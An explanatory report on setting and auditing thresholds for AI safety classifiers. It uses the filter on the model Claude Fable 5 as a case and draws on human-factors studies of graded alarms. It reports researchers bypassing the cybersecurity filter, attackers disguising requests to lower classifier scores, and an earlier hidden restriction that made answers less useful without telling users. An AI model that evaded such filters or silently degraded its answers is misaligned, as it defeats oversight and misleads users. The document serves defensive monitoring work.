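If the number of alerts stays outside its usual range for several days and reviewers find that the extra ones are harmless, the operator should collect a new harmless sample and reset the thresholds. If the extra alerts are correct, raising the thresholds would only hide an increase in harmful requests. A new classifier, a new version of the underlying model or a new group of users is reason enough to recalibrate, even if the number of alerts hasn't changed.

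If harmless scores have risen by 0.3, resetting both thresholds 0.3 higher brings false alerts back to about 5,000 a day. But the number of harmful requests that raise an alarm falls from 61 to 49 a day, and misses rise from 8 to 13. An operator who cares more about misses may prefer to leave the lower threshold alone and hire more reviewers.

New thresholds help only if harmful items still tend to score higher than harmless ones. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a safety classifier's decision is correct. On new datasets, even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, but the models still did well at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones. Resetting a threshold can fix this kind of error because the ranking still holds. It would not have helped the linear probe on long prompts, where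 harmful requests no longer stood out, so the DeepMind researchers needed a different kind of probe.

Operators can sometimes avoid collecting new labels by reweighting the old sample. If coding requests have become twice as common, each coding request in the sample counts double. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this restores the guarantee when the operator knows the right weights and a given request is as likely to be harmful as before.

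The weights are hard to estimate in practice. Leong calculated them from the output of a simple model trained to distinguish old traffic from new. For three of the four safety classifiers, the model separated the two groups so completely that every old item received the same minimum weight. The reweighting then did almost nothing, and there was no sign that the procedure had failed. Simplifying the data first helped on the one type of change where Leong tested it.

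Reweighting cannot help when the requests look the same but the correct labels have changed, for example because the operator has revised its policy. *Available Guardrails* (2026) found that only fresh labels could correct such a change, and that the system could then decide only about half as many cases automatically. Even with 2,000 checks, monitoring detected a small change of this kind only 11% of the time.

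### Finding misses among silent items

Reviewers usually read only alerts, so a harmful request that triggers no alert never gets a label. The operator can measure predictive value from the reviewed alerts but not recall.

Using those alerts to reset the lower threshold can reduce recall with each reset. Suppose an operator collects all the harmful requests that reviewers have found and sets the threshold to catch 95% of them. The sample leaves out harmful requests that scored below the old threshold, so the new threshold is higher, and true recall in the million-request example falls from 92% to 88%. After five such resets it is 71%, although the operator has measured 95% every time.

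To find misses, someone has to review silent requests. In the example, about 8 of the 995,000 silent requests each day are harmful, so a random audit needs about 130,000 reviews to find one miss on average, and an audit of that size still has a 37% chance of finding none.

An operator can do much better by sampling more heavily just below the lower threshold, where most of the misses are.

| Score | Silent requests a day | Expected misses | Reviews per expected miss |
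|---|---|---|---|
| 2.08 to 2.58 | 14,000 | 5.0 | 2,800 |
| 1.58 to 2.08 | 38,600 | 1.9 | 20,000 |
| Below 1.58 | 942,000 | 0.8 | 1,200,000 |

Suppose the operator reviews one in 10 requests from the top band, one in 100 from the middle and one in 10,000 from the bottom. This takes about 1,900 reviews a day and finds a miss roughly every two days. The same number of purely random reviews would find one every ten weeks.

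The operator estimates the total number of misses by weighting each one found by the inverse of its chance of selection. A miss from the top band counts as 10, one from the middle as 100 and one from the bottom as 10,000. Every silent item must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out part of the traffic. The estimate will also be too low if reviewers overlook harmful requests.

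The audit works well only if misses are concentrated near the threshold. If a new kind of attack produced 100 harmful requests a day with scores near zero, the audit would find one about every 100 days, and that discovery would raise the estimated number of misses by 10,000. Operators can check for known weaknesses with less work by regularly running test attacks of many kinds and lengths through the classifier, but this measures recall only on attacks that somebody has thought of.

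## Graded responses in deployed AI filters

Several commercial filters grade content on four levels, but a developer who uses the standard settings picks one level and blocks everything at or above it, which makes the alarm binary. The filter on Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2026, is also binary, although its usual response to a flagged request is milder than a refusal.

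### Settings that developers can choose

Google's Gemini API, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails all sort content into levels like low, medium and high, but each service measures something different. The Azure and Bedrock rows describe the services as of 2025.

| Service | What a higher level means | Levels | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Content is more likely to be unsafe | Negligible, low, medium, high | Block high only, medium and above, low and above, or nothing |
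| Azure AI Content Safety | Content is more severe | Safe, low, medium, high | The lowest severity to reject |
| Bedrock Guardrails | The classifier is more confident that content is harmful | None, low, medium, high | A filter strength: none, low, medium or high |

In Bedrock, a higher filter strength means a lower confidence threshold for blocking. At low strength, the filter blocks only content that the classifier flags with high confidence. At high strength, it also blocks content flagged with low confidence, which produces the most false positives.

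Developers can build a three-level alarm from likelihood or confidence levels by blocking high-rated content and sending medium-rated content to a reviewer. The same rule works less well on a severity scale. Reviewers would receive content rated moderately severe even when the classifier was certain, and the filter would block content rated very severe even when the classifier was unsure.

A developer can find out how many harmless requests a filter will rate as "medium" by running a labelled sample of real traffic through it with blocking turned off, since the label itself doesn't show this. Suppose that of 10,000 harmless requests, the filter rates 10 as high, 50 as medium and 240 as low. Each setting blocks its own level and everything above it, so the false positive rate is 0.1% for high only, 0.6% for medium and above, and 3% for low and above. One run on harmful requests gives the recall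 of every setting in the same way.

### Four categories and one boundary

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

For cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes four categories of use. "Dual use" means that an activity can help both attackers and defenders.

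| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
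| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Four categories could support four different responses, but the classifier has only one boundary. Every request that crosses it gets the same treatment, whether the request is for ransomware or for a scan of a public website. Anthropic has also proposed a five-level severity scale, but it rates methods of bypassing the filter, not individual requests.

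The categories also don't measure how likely a request is to be malicious. A request for a penetration test is in a high-risk category because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands, even though it may be more likely to come from a security professional than from a criminal. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The wording of a request often doesn't reveal this, so even a classifier that interpreted the text perfectly would make mistakes.

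Information about the user can help when the text alone is not enough to judge a request. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give approved organisations access with fewer restrictions. If harmful requests are rarer among verified users, the operator can justify a higher threshold for them without changing the classifier.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately chose a low threshold, in signal detection terms, so the classifier flags many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin". Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier, and that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

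The usual reason for setting a lower threshold is that it misses fewer harmful requests. A lower threshold also makes it harder to get dangerous requests past the filter. Someone who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches the probably harmless requests in the margin, and would have to get much further to reach the dangerous ones.

Suppose attackers in the million-request example can disguise their requests well enough to lower the scores by 0.5 standard deviations. At the original lower threshold of 2.58, recall falls from 92% to 82%. Lowering the threshold by the same 0.5 restores recall, but this margin raises false alerts from about 5,000 to about 19,000 a day.

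### Fallback as a softened response

When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it, and the app tells the user about the switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses until they edit the message or choose another model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the main programming interface for developers instead blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has turned on fallback.

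Fable 5's filter is a binary alarm that passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, with no separate response for weak suspicion. A user may still see three outcomes (an answer from Fable 5, an answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal), because Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems and may refuse the request. These outcomes come from two binary alarms in sequence, each with its own classifier, whereas a three-level alarm applies two thresholds to one score.

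Anthropic's response to a flagged request depends on which type of classifier flagged it, regardless of how strong the suspicion is. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a flagged cybersecurity request goes to an older model, while a suspected distillation attempt gets no answer.

Fallback changes the costs on both sides of the decision. A false positive costs less than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer. Catching a harmful request is also worth less, because the weaker model may give some help. Let F′ be the cost of a needless fallback and M′ the harm that remains when the weaker model handles a harmful request. As before, M is the cost of a miss and p the probability of harm. Fallback has a lower expected cost than allowing the request when

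p > F′ / (M − M′ + F′)

The next table compares a filter that refuses with one that falls back, using invented costs for the million-request service. Both rows assume that a miss costs 1,000 and that there are no reviewers.

| Response | Cost of a false positive | Harm that remains | Threshold | False positives a day | Harmful requests caught | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20 | 0 | 2% | 440 | 75 | 33,800 |
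| Fallback | 4 | 50 | 0.4% | 1,670 | 86 | 25,300 |

The operator who falls back should accept nearly four times as many false positives, because each one does much less damage. When the response is mild, a high false positive rate is therefore weaker evidence that the threshold is badly set.

How mild the response is depends on the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collected results from several independent testers. One of them, Vals AI, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered flagged questions amounting to about 38% of the whole set. For users with questions like these, falling back to Opus 4.8 removed most of the harm of a false positive.

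The gap may be larger for longer work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long autonomous tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

A single false positive can also affect many later requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The flagged message is still in the conversation then and may trigger the filter again. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can lose access to Fable 5 because of text somebody else wrote.

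### How often Fable 5 fell back at launch

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The second figure rules out a misplaced decimal point in the first, although 0.05% has appeared in the press.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its restriction on frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This figure excludes the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and it is a share of traffic, not sessions.

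The restriction on AI development originally made Fable 5's answers less useful without telling the user. After criticism from researchers, Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback. The company explained its original choice by saying that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so it has to be more robust, whereas a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026). Telling users about an alert is fairer to them, but it may require a wider margin and so produce more false positives.

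The 5% figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to catch, so it is not exactly a false positive rate. If harmful sessions are rare, though, it is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate per session. The rate per request could be much lower. If every session had 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of triggering the filter, 5% per session would mean 0.26% per request. If the triggers instead clustered, with five in each affected session, the rate would be 1.25%.

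An average over all sessions also conceals large differences between users. The testers in *The Batch* found much higher rates on their own questions:

| Test | Share that Fable 5 did not answer itself |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
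| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These rates are consistent with Anthropic's 5%, because tests of AI models contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations do, and therefore more of what the classifiers detect. Someone who uses Fable 5 to edit letters may never see a fallback, but a biologist at launch would have seen one on nearly every request.

Anthropic has also published some evidence on misses. It tested the cybersecurity safeguards on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build a working attack from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a recall of 99.3%. But each attempt could run for up to 300 turns, and the first flag came after 27 turns on average. With that many turns, a filter can catch almost every attempt while missing most of the individual turns. The model may also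 have made progress before the flag.

Fable 5 complied with none of the single harmful requests that an outside partner tested. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so we can't use this result to put an upper limit on the miss rate. Requests from determined attackers are also harder to catch than ordinary test requests. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours, but they had not reliably completed a long attack by the time Fable 5 was released.

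### A test with exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated report, describes an informal false-positive test of Fable 5 on 120 questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so not every Claude model avoids these questions.

The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects:

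| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

This is a stratified sample, in which the tester divided the questions into groups and decided how many to take from each. It works well for comparing subjects, but the 36% total depends on which subjects the tester chose. Half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, a far larger share than in most people's conversations. Replacing chemistry and medicine with history and law would probably have made the total much lower, even with the same filter.

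To estimate the rate for real traffic, an operator multiplies each subject's rate by its share of the traffic and adds up the results. Suppose high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine each make up 1% of requests, virology makes up 0.1%, and the filter never blocks anything else. The calculation is

1% × 100% + 1% × 60% + 1% × 53% + 0.1% × 73% = about 2.2%

For a biology tutoring service, the same rates would give a total close to 100%. Neither figure is a property of the filter alone.

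The 36% also counts all 11 blocked virology questions as false positives, although the tester included virology as a subject the filter was supposed to flag. The filter blocked 32 of the 105 questions on other subjects, or 30%.

With only 15 questions per subject, the individual rates are rough too. The report emphasises that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology. If both subjects had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The filter blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the true rate for these subjects could still be as high as 6%, which is higher than Anthropic's figure for all sessions.

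The zero for computer security is surprising given the nearly 100% that Vals AI reported for its cybersecurity questions. The tester suggests that the cybersecurity classifier may flag requests for code or practical help but not conceptual questions. If so, an operator who tested it only on exam questions would badly underestimate its false positives among programmers.

The test does provide strong evidence that the filter blocked a great deal of ordinary coursework. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another asked how long the body takes to restore a chemical that muscles use in intense exercise. This is consistent with *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in which Anthropic says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

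### Retraining and moving the threshold

Anthropic has changed Fable 5's classifiers at least twice since launch, and the first change increased false positives. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

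Anthropic said the researchers had reached only the safety margin. Many less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it brought Fable 5 back on July 1. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say by how much.

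The 99% figure is the classifier's recall for one known technique and doesn't show how well it catches anything else. If Anthropic is right, the classifier's miss gave attackers very little, but the company lost nearly three weeks of public access to its best model. An operator in that position has a reason to set a lower threshold than the direct harm alone would justify.

The second change, in August, reduced false positives. Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should flag, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about health and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable 5, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

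An 85% reduction could come from a higher threshold or a better classifier, and the two have very different consequences. The table applies the same reduction to false alerts in the million-request example.

| | d′ | Lower threshold | False alerts a day | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2.58 | 5,000 | 8 |
| Higher threshold only | 4 | 3.17 | 750 | 20 |
| Better classifier, same recall | 4.6 | 3.17 | 750 | 8 |

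The drop in false alerts is consistent with both the second row and the third. The miss rate would distinguish them, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give one. It says only that Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement's diagram shows the boundary moving towards more dangerous requests, and its text says the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, so both changes probably contributed.

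A change in the rules alone can also reduce false positives. At launch, the policy was to block almost all biology, so an alert on a question about giraffes was correct, even if it looked absurd to a student. The August rules allow such questions. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in the company's tests were for requests it now considers acceptable.

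By September, biology had gone from the most heavily blocked subject to one of three areas where Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest, along with distillation and frontier AI development. The company doesn't give the rates. It charges for requests that its classifiers block in these three areas before an answer begins, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but doesn't charge for such blocks in other areas. False positives in biology may therefore be rarer but cost the user more.

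Anthropic also changes the boundary from one model to the next. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more frequent triggers than on Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. Similarly, Opus 5 doesn't fall back on biology questions, but the more capable Opus 5.5 has safeguards similar to those of Fable 5. Each miss does more harm when the model is more capable, which justifies a lower threshold even if the requests and the classifier stay the same.

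### A second classifier for the warnings

Operators can also reduce false positives with a cascade, which sends flagged requests to a second, stronger classifier. In the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5, a probe screens every request and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from *The Batch*, Opus 5 uses the same design.

In the million-request example, the first classifier raises 4,931 warnings a day, of which 31 are true. Suppose the second classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%:

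1. **Harmful warnings.** The second classifier keeps 95% of the 31, or about 30, and clears one or two by mistake.
2. **Harmless warnings.** It keeps 2% of the 4,900, or 98, and clears the rest.
3. **Total.** About 128 warnings remain, and 23% of them are true, compared with 0.6% before.

The second classifier would perform badly alone because its 2% false positive rate, applied to all traffic, would produce 20,000 false alerts a day. In a cascade, a harmless request triggers an alert only if both classifiers flag it, so the two false positive rates multiply.

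The operator can flag alarms immediately, as the Google DeepMind filter does, or have the second classifier read them too. The table compares these designs with each classifier on its own.

| Design | Requests the second classifier reads | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone, at the lower threshold | 0 | 92 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
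| Second classifier alone | 1,000,000 | 95 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Cascade that reads only the warnings | 4,931 | 91 | 198 | 31% |
| Cascade that reads all alerts | 5,092 | 88 | 100 | 47% |

Reading the alarms as well adds only 161 requests and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears three harmful requests that the first classifier had scored highly. The upper threshold prevents those three from being cleared but adds 98 false positives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed harmful request is compared with a false positive.

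A cascade also saves compute. If the second classifier uses 1,000 times as much compute per request as the probe, this cascade uses about 0.6% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every request. The saving shrinks as the probe flags more traffic, because the second classifier's compute use is proportional to the share of traffic it reads.

The second classifier's false positives limit how far the operator should lower the first threshold, even though a machine reading costs very little. Suppose a reading costs 0.01, a wrongful block costs 20 and a miss costs 1,000. The average cost of reading a harmless request is then 0.01 + 2% × 20 = 0.41, nearly all of it from wrongful blocks. With these costs, the best lower threshold for a cascade that reads all alerts is about 2.37, only slightly below the original 2.58.

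All these figures depend on the two classifiers making independent errors. In practice, both may wrongly flag a request for the same reason. Suppose a tenth of the 4,900 false warnings are requests that the second classifier always flags, such as security students' questions about malware. It would keep all 490 of those and 88 of the rest (2%). Including the true warnings, the total would be about 608, nearly five times as many as with independent errors, and only 5% of them would be true.

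The second classifier's recall may also be lower, because the harmful requests in the warning band are the ones that were hard for the first classifier to recognise, and they may be harder for the second too. An operator should therefore measure the second classifier's error rates on requests that the first has flagged, since error rates measured on ordinary traffic will probably be too low.

In Fable 5's filter, the final decision combines the second classifier's judgement with the probe's. The probe's score is still useful at this stage because a request that only just reached the threshold deserves less suspicion than one that scored far above it. In the bell-curve model, a second classifier with 95% recall at a 2% false positive rate has a d′ of 3.7. If its errors were independent of the first classifier's, the best combination of their scores would have a d′ of √(4² + 3.7²), or about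 5.4.

The more often real classifiers make the same mistakes, the further they will fall short of that figure. Some benefit probably remains, because the Google DeepMind cascade made fewer errors than either of its classifiers alone, which would have been impossible if both had always been wrong about the same requests.

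## How operators respond to warnings and alarms

When a person handles a filter's alerts, the filter's performance also depends on how that person responds. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means trusting the system while it is silent. For example, a pilot complies by looking at the traffic display whenever a collision alert sounds, and relies on the system by never looking at the display between alerts.

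*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) explains that false alerts weaken compliance and misses weaken reliance. A low threshold therefore tends to produce high reliance and low compliance. High reliance lets operators concentrate on other work, but it can be dangerous because an operator who never checks the raw data won't notice when the system misses a rare event.

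In a three-level alarm, the lower threshold determines how much operators can trust the absence of an alert, and the upper threshold determines how much they can trust an alarm. Most AI filters pass requests that trigger no alert without showing them to anyone, so reviewers have to rely on the filter for those requests and can only decide how to treat the alerts.

### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

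People comply with alarms less after many false ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) sort people's responses to a given type of alert into three patterns. Some people respond to at least 90% of the alerts, and some to at most 10%. The rest respond about as often as the alerts are true, which the researchers call probability matching. For example, if 30% of alarms are true, they respond to roughly 30% of alarms.

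Predictive value strongly affects which pattern people adopt. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the predictive value rose from 50% to 90%. When the predictive value was below about 40%, many more participants ignored nearly every alarm.

Probability matching produces more errors than always choosing the response that is right more often. Suppose a share q of alarms is true and the operator has no other information. An operator who matches responds to a share q of alarms, so true alarms that are ignored make up q(1 − q) of all alarms, and false alarms that get a response make up the same share. The total error rate is 2q(1 − q), which is 42% when q = 30%. Ignoring every alarm would be wrong only 30% of the time, although few designers would want operators to do that.

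### First comparisons with binary alarms

In the 1988 study that introduced graded alerts, Sorkin and colleagues had participants do a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. Participants had to decide whether the numbers came from a "signal" or "no-signal" condition, and an automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that graded alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to their load.

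The experiment had only four participants, so the evidence was thin. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, point out that the graded alerts had no effect on tracking and improved monitoring only when tracking was difficult.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger experiment on the simulated chemical plant, with 60 participants in four groups. Wiczorek and colleagues summarise the results for participants who had no way to check an alert:

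| System | Level | Predictive value | Share of alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Alarm | 43% | about 70% |
| Three-level | Alarm | 88% | 99% |
| | Warning | 29% | 31% |

Participants using the three-level system answered almost every alarm, and they answered warnings about as often as warnings were true. Overall, they answered 47% of alerts and ignored more than the binary group did. The cry-wolf effect had shifted to the warnings, where ignoring an alert is more often correct.

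The published rates suggest that, if participants couldn't tell true from false alerts within a level, the binary group would have made about 27 unnecessary repairs per 100 containers and the three-level group about 13. The groups would have responded to about 20 and 19 true alerts, respectively. The three-level group also did better on the other task, calculating and placing orders for chemicals.

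### Two, three and four levels

Wiczorek and colleagues then used the same simulated plant to test whether a fourth level would help. They randomly assigned 44 master's students to a binary, three-level or four-level system. All three systems had a d′ of 1.7 and a base rate of 30%, and each raised 68 alerts per 100 containers.

For each container, the student saw a coloured light and a message such as "potentially too high", and had five seconds to decide whether to click a repair button. The student had no other information about the container. Meanwhile, the student had to subtract three-digit numbers to work out how much of each chemical to order. Each correct order earned 1.5 points. Each wrong decision about a container, whether repairing a sound one or ignoring a faulty one, lost 2 points.

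The students first practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision. The researchers then told them the true predictive value of each level, so they had good information about how far to trust the alerts. These are the average responses in the main session:

| System | Level | Predictive value | Alerts | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Alarm | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three-level | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
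| | Warning | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four-level | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber warning | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow warning | 18% | 34 | 1 |

The total number of responses was 38 with the binary alarm, 28 with three levels and 29 with four, but these differences were not statistically significant. The number of wrong decisions did differ significantly. Students made the fewest with four levels and the most with the binary alarm.

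Graded alerts reduced unnecessary repairs, but the researchers found no significant difference in missed faults, which are usually the more dangerous error. The number of correct orders didn't differ either, unlike in the earlier experiment. The researchers suggest this was because the binary group answered only 55% of alarms this time, compared with 70% before, so there was less work for graded alerts to save.

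### What an ideal operator would do

One way to separate the alarm systems' contribution to the improvement from the students' is to calculate the errors of an ideal operator, who knows the predictive values and always makes the better choice. Because either error carries a 2-point penalty, this operator responds to an alert only if it is more likely to be true than false.

- **Binary alarm.** Only 29 of the 68 alarms are true. The ideal operator ignores them all and makes 29 errors, compared with 39 for answering them all.
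- **Three levels.** The operator answers the 16 alarms, 2 of which are false, and ignores the 52 warnings, 15 of which are true. That makes 17 errors.
- **Four levels.** The operator again answers the alarms and makes 2 errors. Ignoring the yellow warnings adds 6. Half of the 18 amber warnings are true, so they add 9 errors whatever the operator does. The total is again 17.

The next table compares these figures with the errors that the students' response rates would produce if students could not tell true alerts from false ones within a level.

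| System | Ideal operator's errors | Students' errors | Unnecessary repairs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 29 | about 35 | 21.8 | 12.8 |
| Three-level | 17 | about 22 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Four-level | 17 | about 18 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The binary group answered just over half of its alarms, which the researchers describe as a cry-wolf effect. Under the study's penalties, however, the students should have answered even fewer. Ignoring alarms would be a mistake in a real plant, where a missed fault normally does more harm than an unnecessary repair.

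A fourth level gives the ideal operator no advantage, but it helped the students. With three levels, they answered 12 warnings that were probably false, which added about 5 errors. With four levels, they answered 12 amber warnings and almost no yellow ones. A response to an amber warning was as likely to be right as wrong, so these responses added no errors on average.

The value of an extra level also depends on the penalties, because the level helps an ideal operator only if it changes what the operator should do about some of the alerts. If the penalty for a miss were three times that for an unnecessary repair, the ideal operator would answer any alert with a predictive value above 25%. That includes the warnings in the three-level system, so the operator would answer all 68 alerts and make 39 unnecessary repairs, as with the binary alarm. With four levels, the operator could ignore the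 yellow warnings, which would reduce the total penalty from the equivalent of 39 unnecessary repairs to 29. If the penalty for a miss were ten times that for an unnecessary repair, even yellow warnings would be worth answering, and grading the alerts would not reduce the total penalty.

### A stricter binary alarm

Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that the four-level group treated yellow warnings almost as if there were no alarm. The students may have turned the four-level system into a binary one with a stricter threshold, between yellow and amber. In that case, a real binary alarm with the same threshold should work just as well.

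Zirk and colleagues tested this with 60 students on the same simulated plant and analysed results from 59. They compared the three earlier systems with a strict binary alarm, which sounded only for containers that would have raised an amber warning or an alarm in the four-level system. The strict alarm had a predictive value of 69%. It missed about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, while the other systems missed only one.

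The students who used the strict alarm nevertheless had the fewest misses. When the researchers ranked all participants from fewest misses to most, the average rank was 14 for the strict alarm, 32 for four levels, 35 for the original binary alarm and 40 for three levels. The strict alarm also gave the highest combined d′, which measures how well the person and the system together separated faulty from sound containers.

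The four-level system had a significantly higher combined d′ than the original binary alarm, but the three-level system did not. Performance on the ordering task was about the same in all four groups.

Students did better with the strict alarm because it was easy to use well, not because it provided better information. Someone who follows it exactly makes about 11 unnecessary repairs and 7 misses, or 18 errors in total. An ideal operator with three or four levels also makes 18, counting the one faulty container that raises no alert. Every student who had the strict alarm made the same number of misses and the same number of unnecessary repairs, which suggests that they all simply followed it.

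In the four-level group, 10 of the 14 students ignored almost all yellow warnings, and half answered almost all amber ones. Many of them therefore used the system much like a strict binary alarm, but less consistently than the students who had one, which explains much of the earlier result.

A strict binary alarm may not be best everywhere, because the experiment penalised both errors equally, which suited the strict threshold. If a miss were penalised ten times as heavily as an unnecessary repair, following the strict alarm would give a total penalty of 11 + 7 × 10 = 81, compared with 39 + 1 × 10 = 49 for answering every alert from the original binary alarm.

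Zirk and colleagues recommend strict binary alarms for reducing misses, but they doubt that designers will accept a system that gives no alarm during many real faults. They consider four levels a reasonable compromise. They also suggest that strict thresholds may suit medical monitoring. A patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a higher threshold delays an alarm but may not prevent it. If a filter checks each request only once, it can't flag a missed request later.

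### Student pilots who gained nothing from a third level

Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a third alert level in either of two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while a small display showed nearby aircraft. They had to click on any aircraft that would come within 3 miles. To help them, an imperfect alert either changed the colour of the display's border or gave a spoken warning.

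Each pilot used both a binary and a three-level alert. The middle level, spoken as "traffic traffic", signalled that an aircraft would pass at 3 or 4 miles. This was either a narrow conflict or a near miss. The second experiment used a lower threshold, so the binary alert produced more false alerts and fewer misses.

In the first experiment, the pilots were equally fast and accurate with both kinds of alert, but their tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels, mainly when the alerts were visual. In the second experiment, pilots again did no better overall with three levels. When tracking was difficult, they detected conflicts less accurately with the three-level alert, and they responded more slowly if it was also visual.

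The published event counts help to explain why:

| | Binary alarms that were true | Three-level alarms that were true | Warnings that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 36 of 46 (78%) | 30 of 37 (81%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Experiment 2 | 42 of 58 (72%) | 30 of 42 (71%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

In the chemical plant, grading alarms raised their predictive value from 43% to 88%. For the pilots, grading hardly changed the predictive value, so they had little reason to trust the top level more than an ordinary binary alarm. The three-level alert also interrupted them more often, with 58 alerts instead of 46 in the first experiment.

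The comparison was also uneven because the three-level alert seems to have been less accurate than the binary alert in both experiments. In the first experiment, the three-level alert had a d′ of 1.15, counting half of the warnings as alarms, compared with 1.33 for the binary alert. The paper later gives the three-level figure as about 1.55, but the event counts fit 1.15 much better. For the second experiment, the paper gives nearly equal values of 1.52 and 1.54, but the same calculation from its event counts yields about 1.1 for the three-level alert and 1.4 for the binary alert.

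These results are good evidence that adding an alarm level doesn't automatically help. But the pilots never had a third level that separated true alerts from false ones well, so the results are weaker evidence against that kind of level.

When the threshold was lowered in the second experiment, the pilots' own d′ rose from 1.89 to 3.38 and their tracking improved, although they sometimes responded about a second later. Wickens and Colcombe think that the pilots spent less time watching the traffic display because they expected the system to miss less, but they could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. The two experiments also used different pilots.

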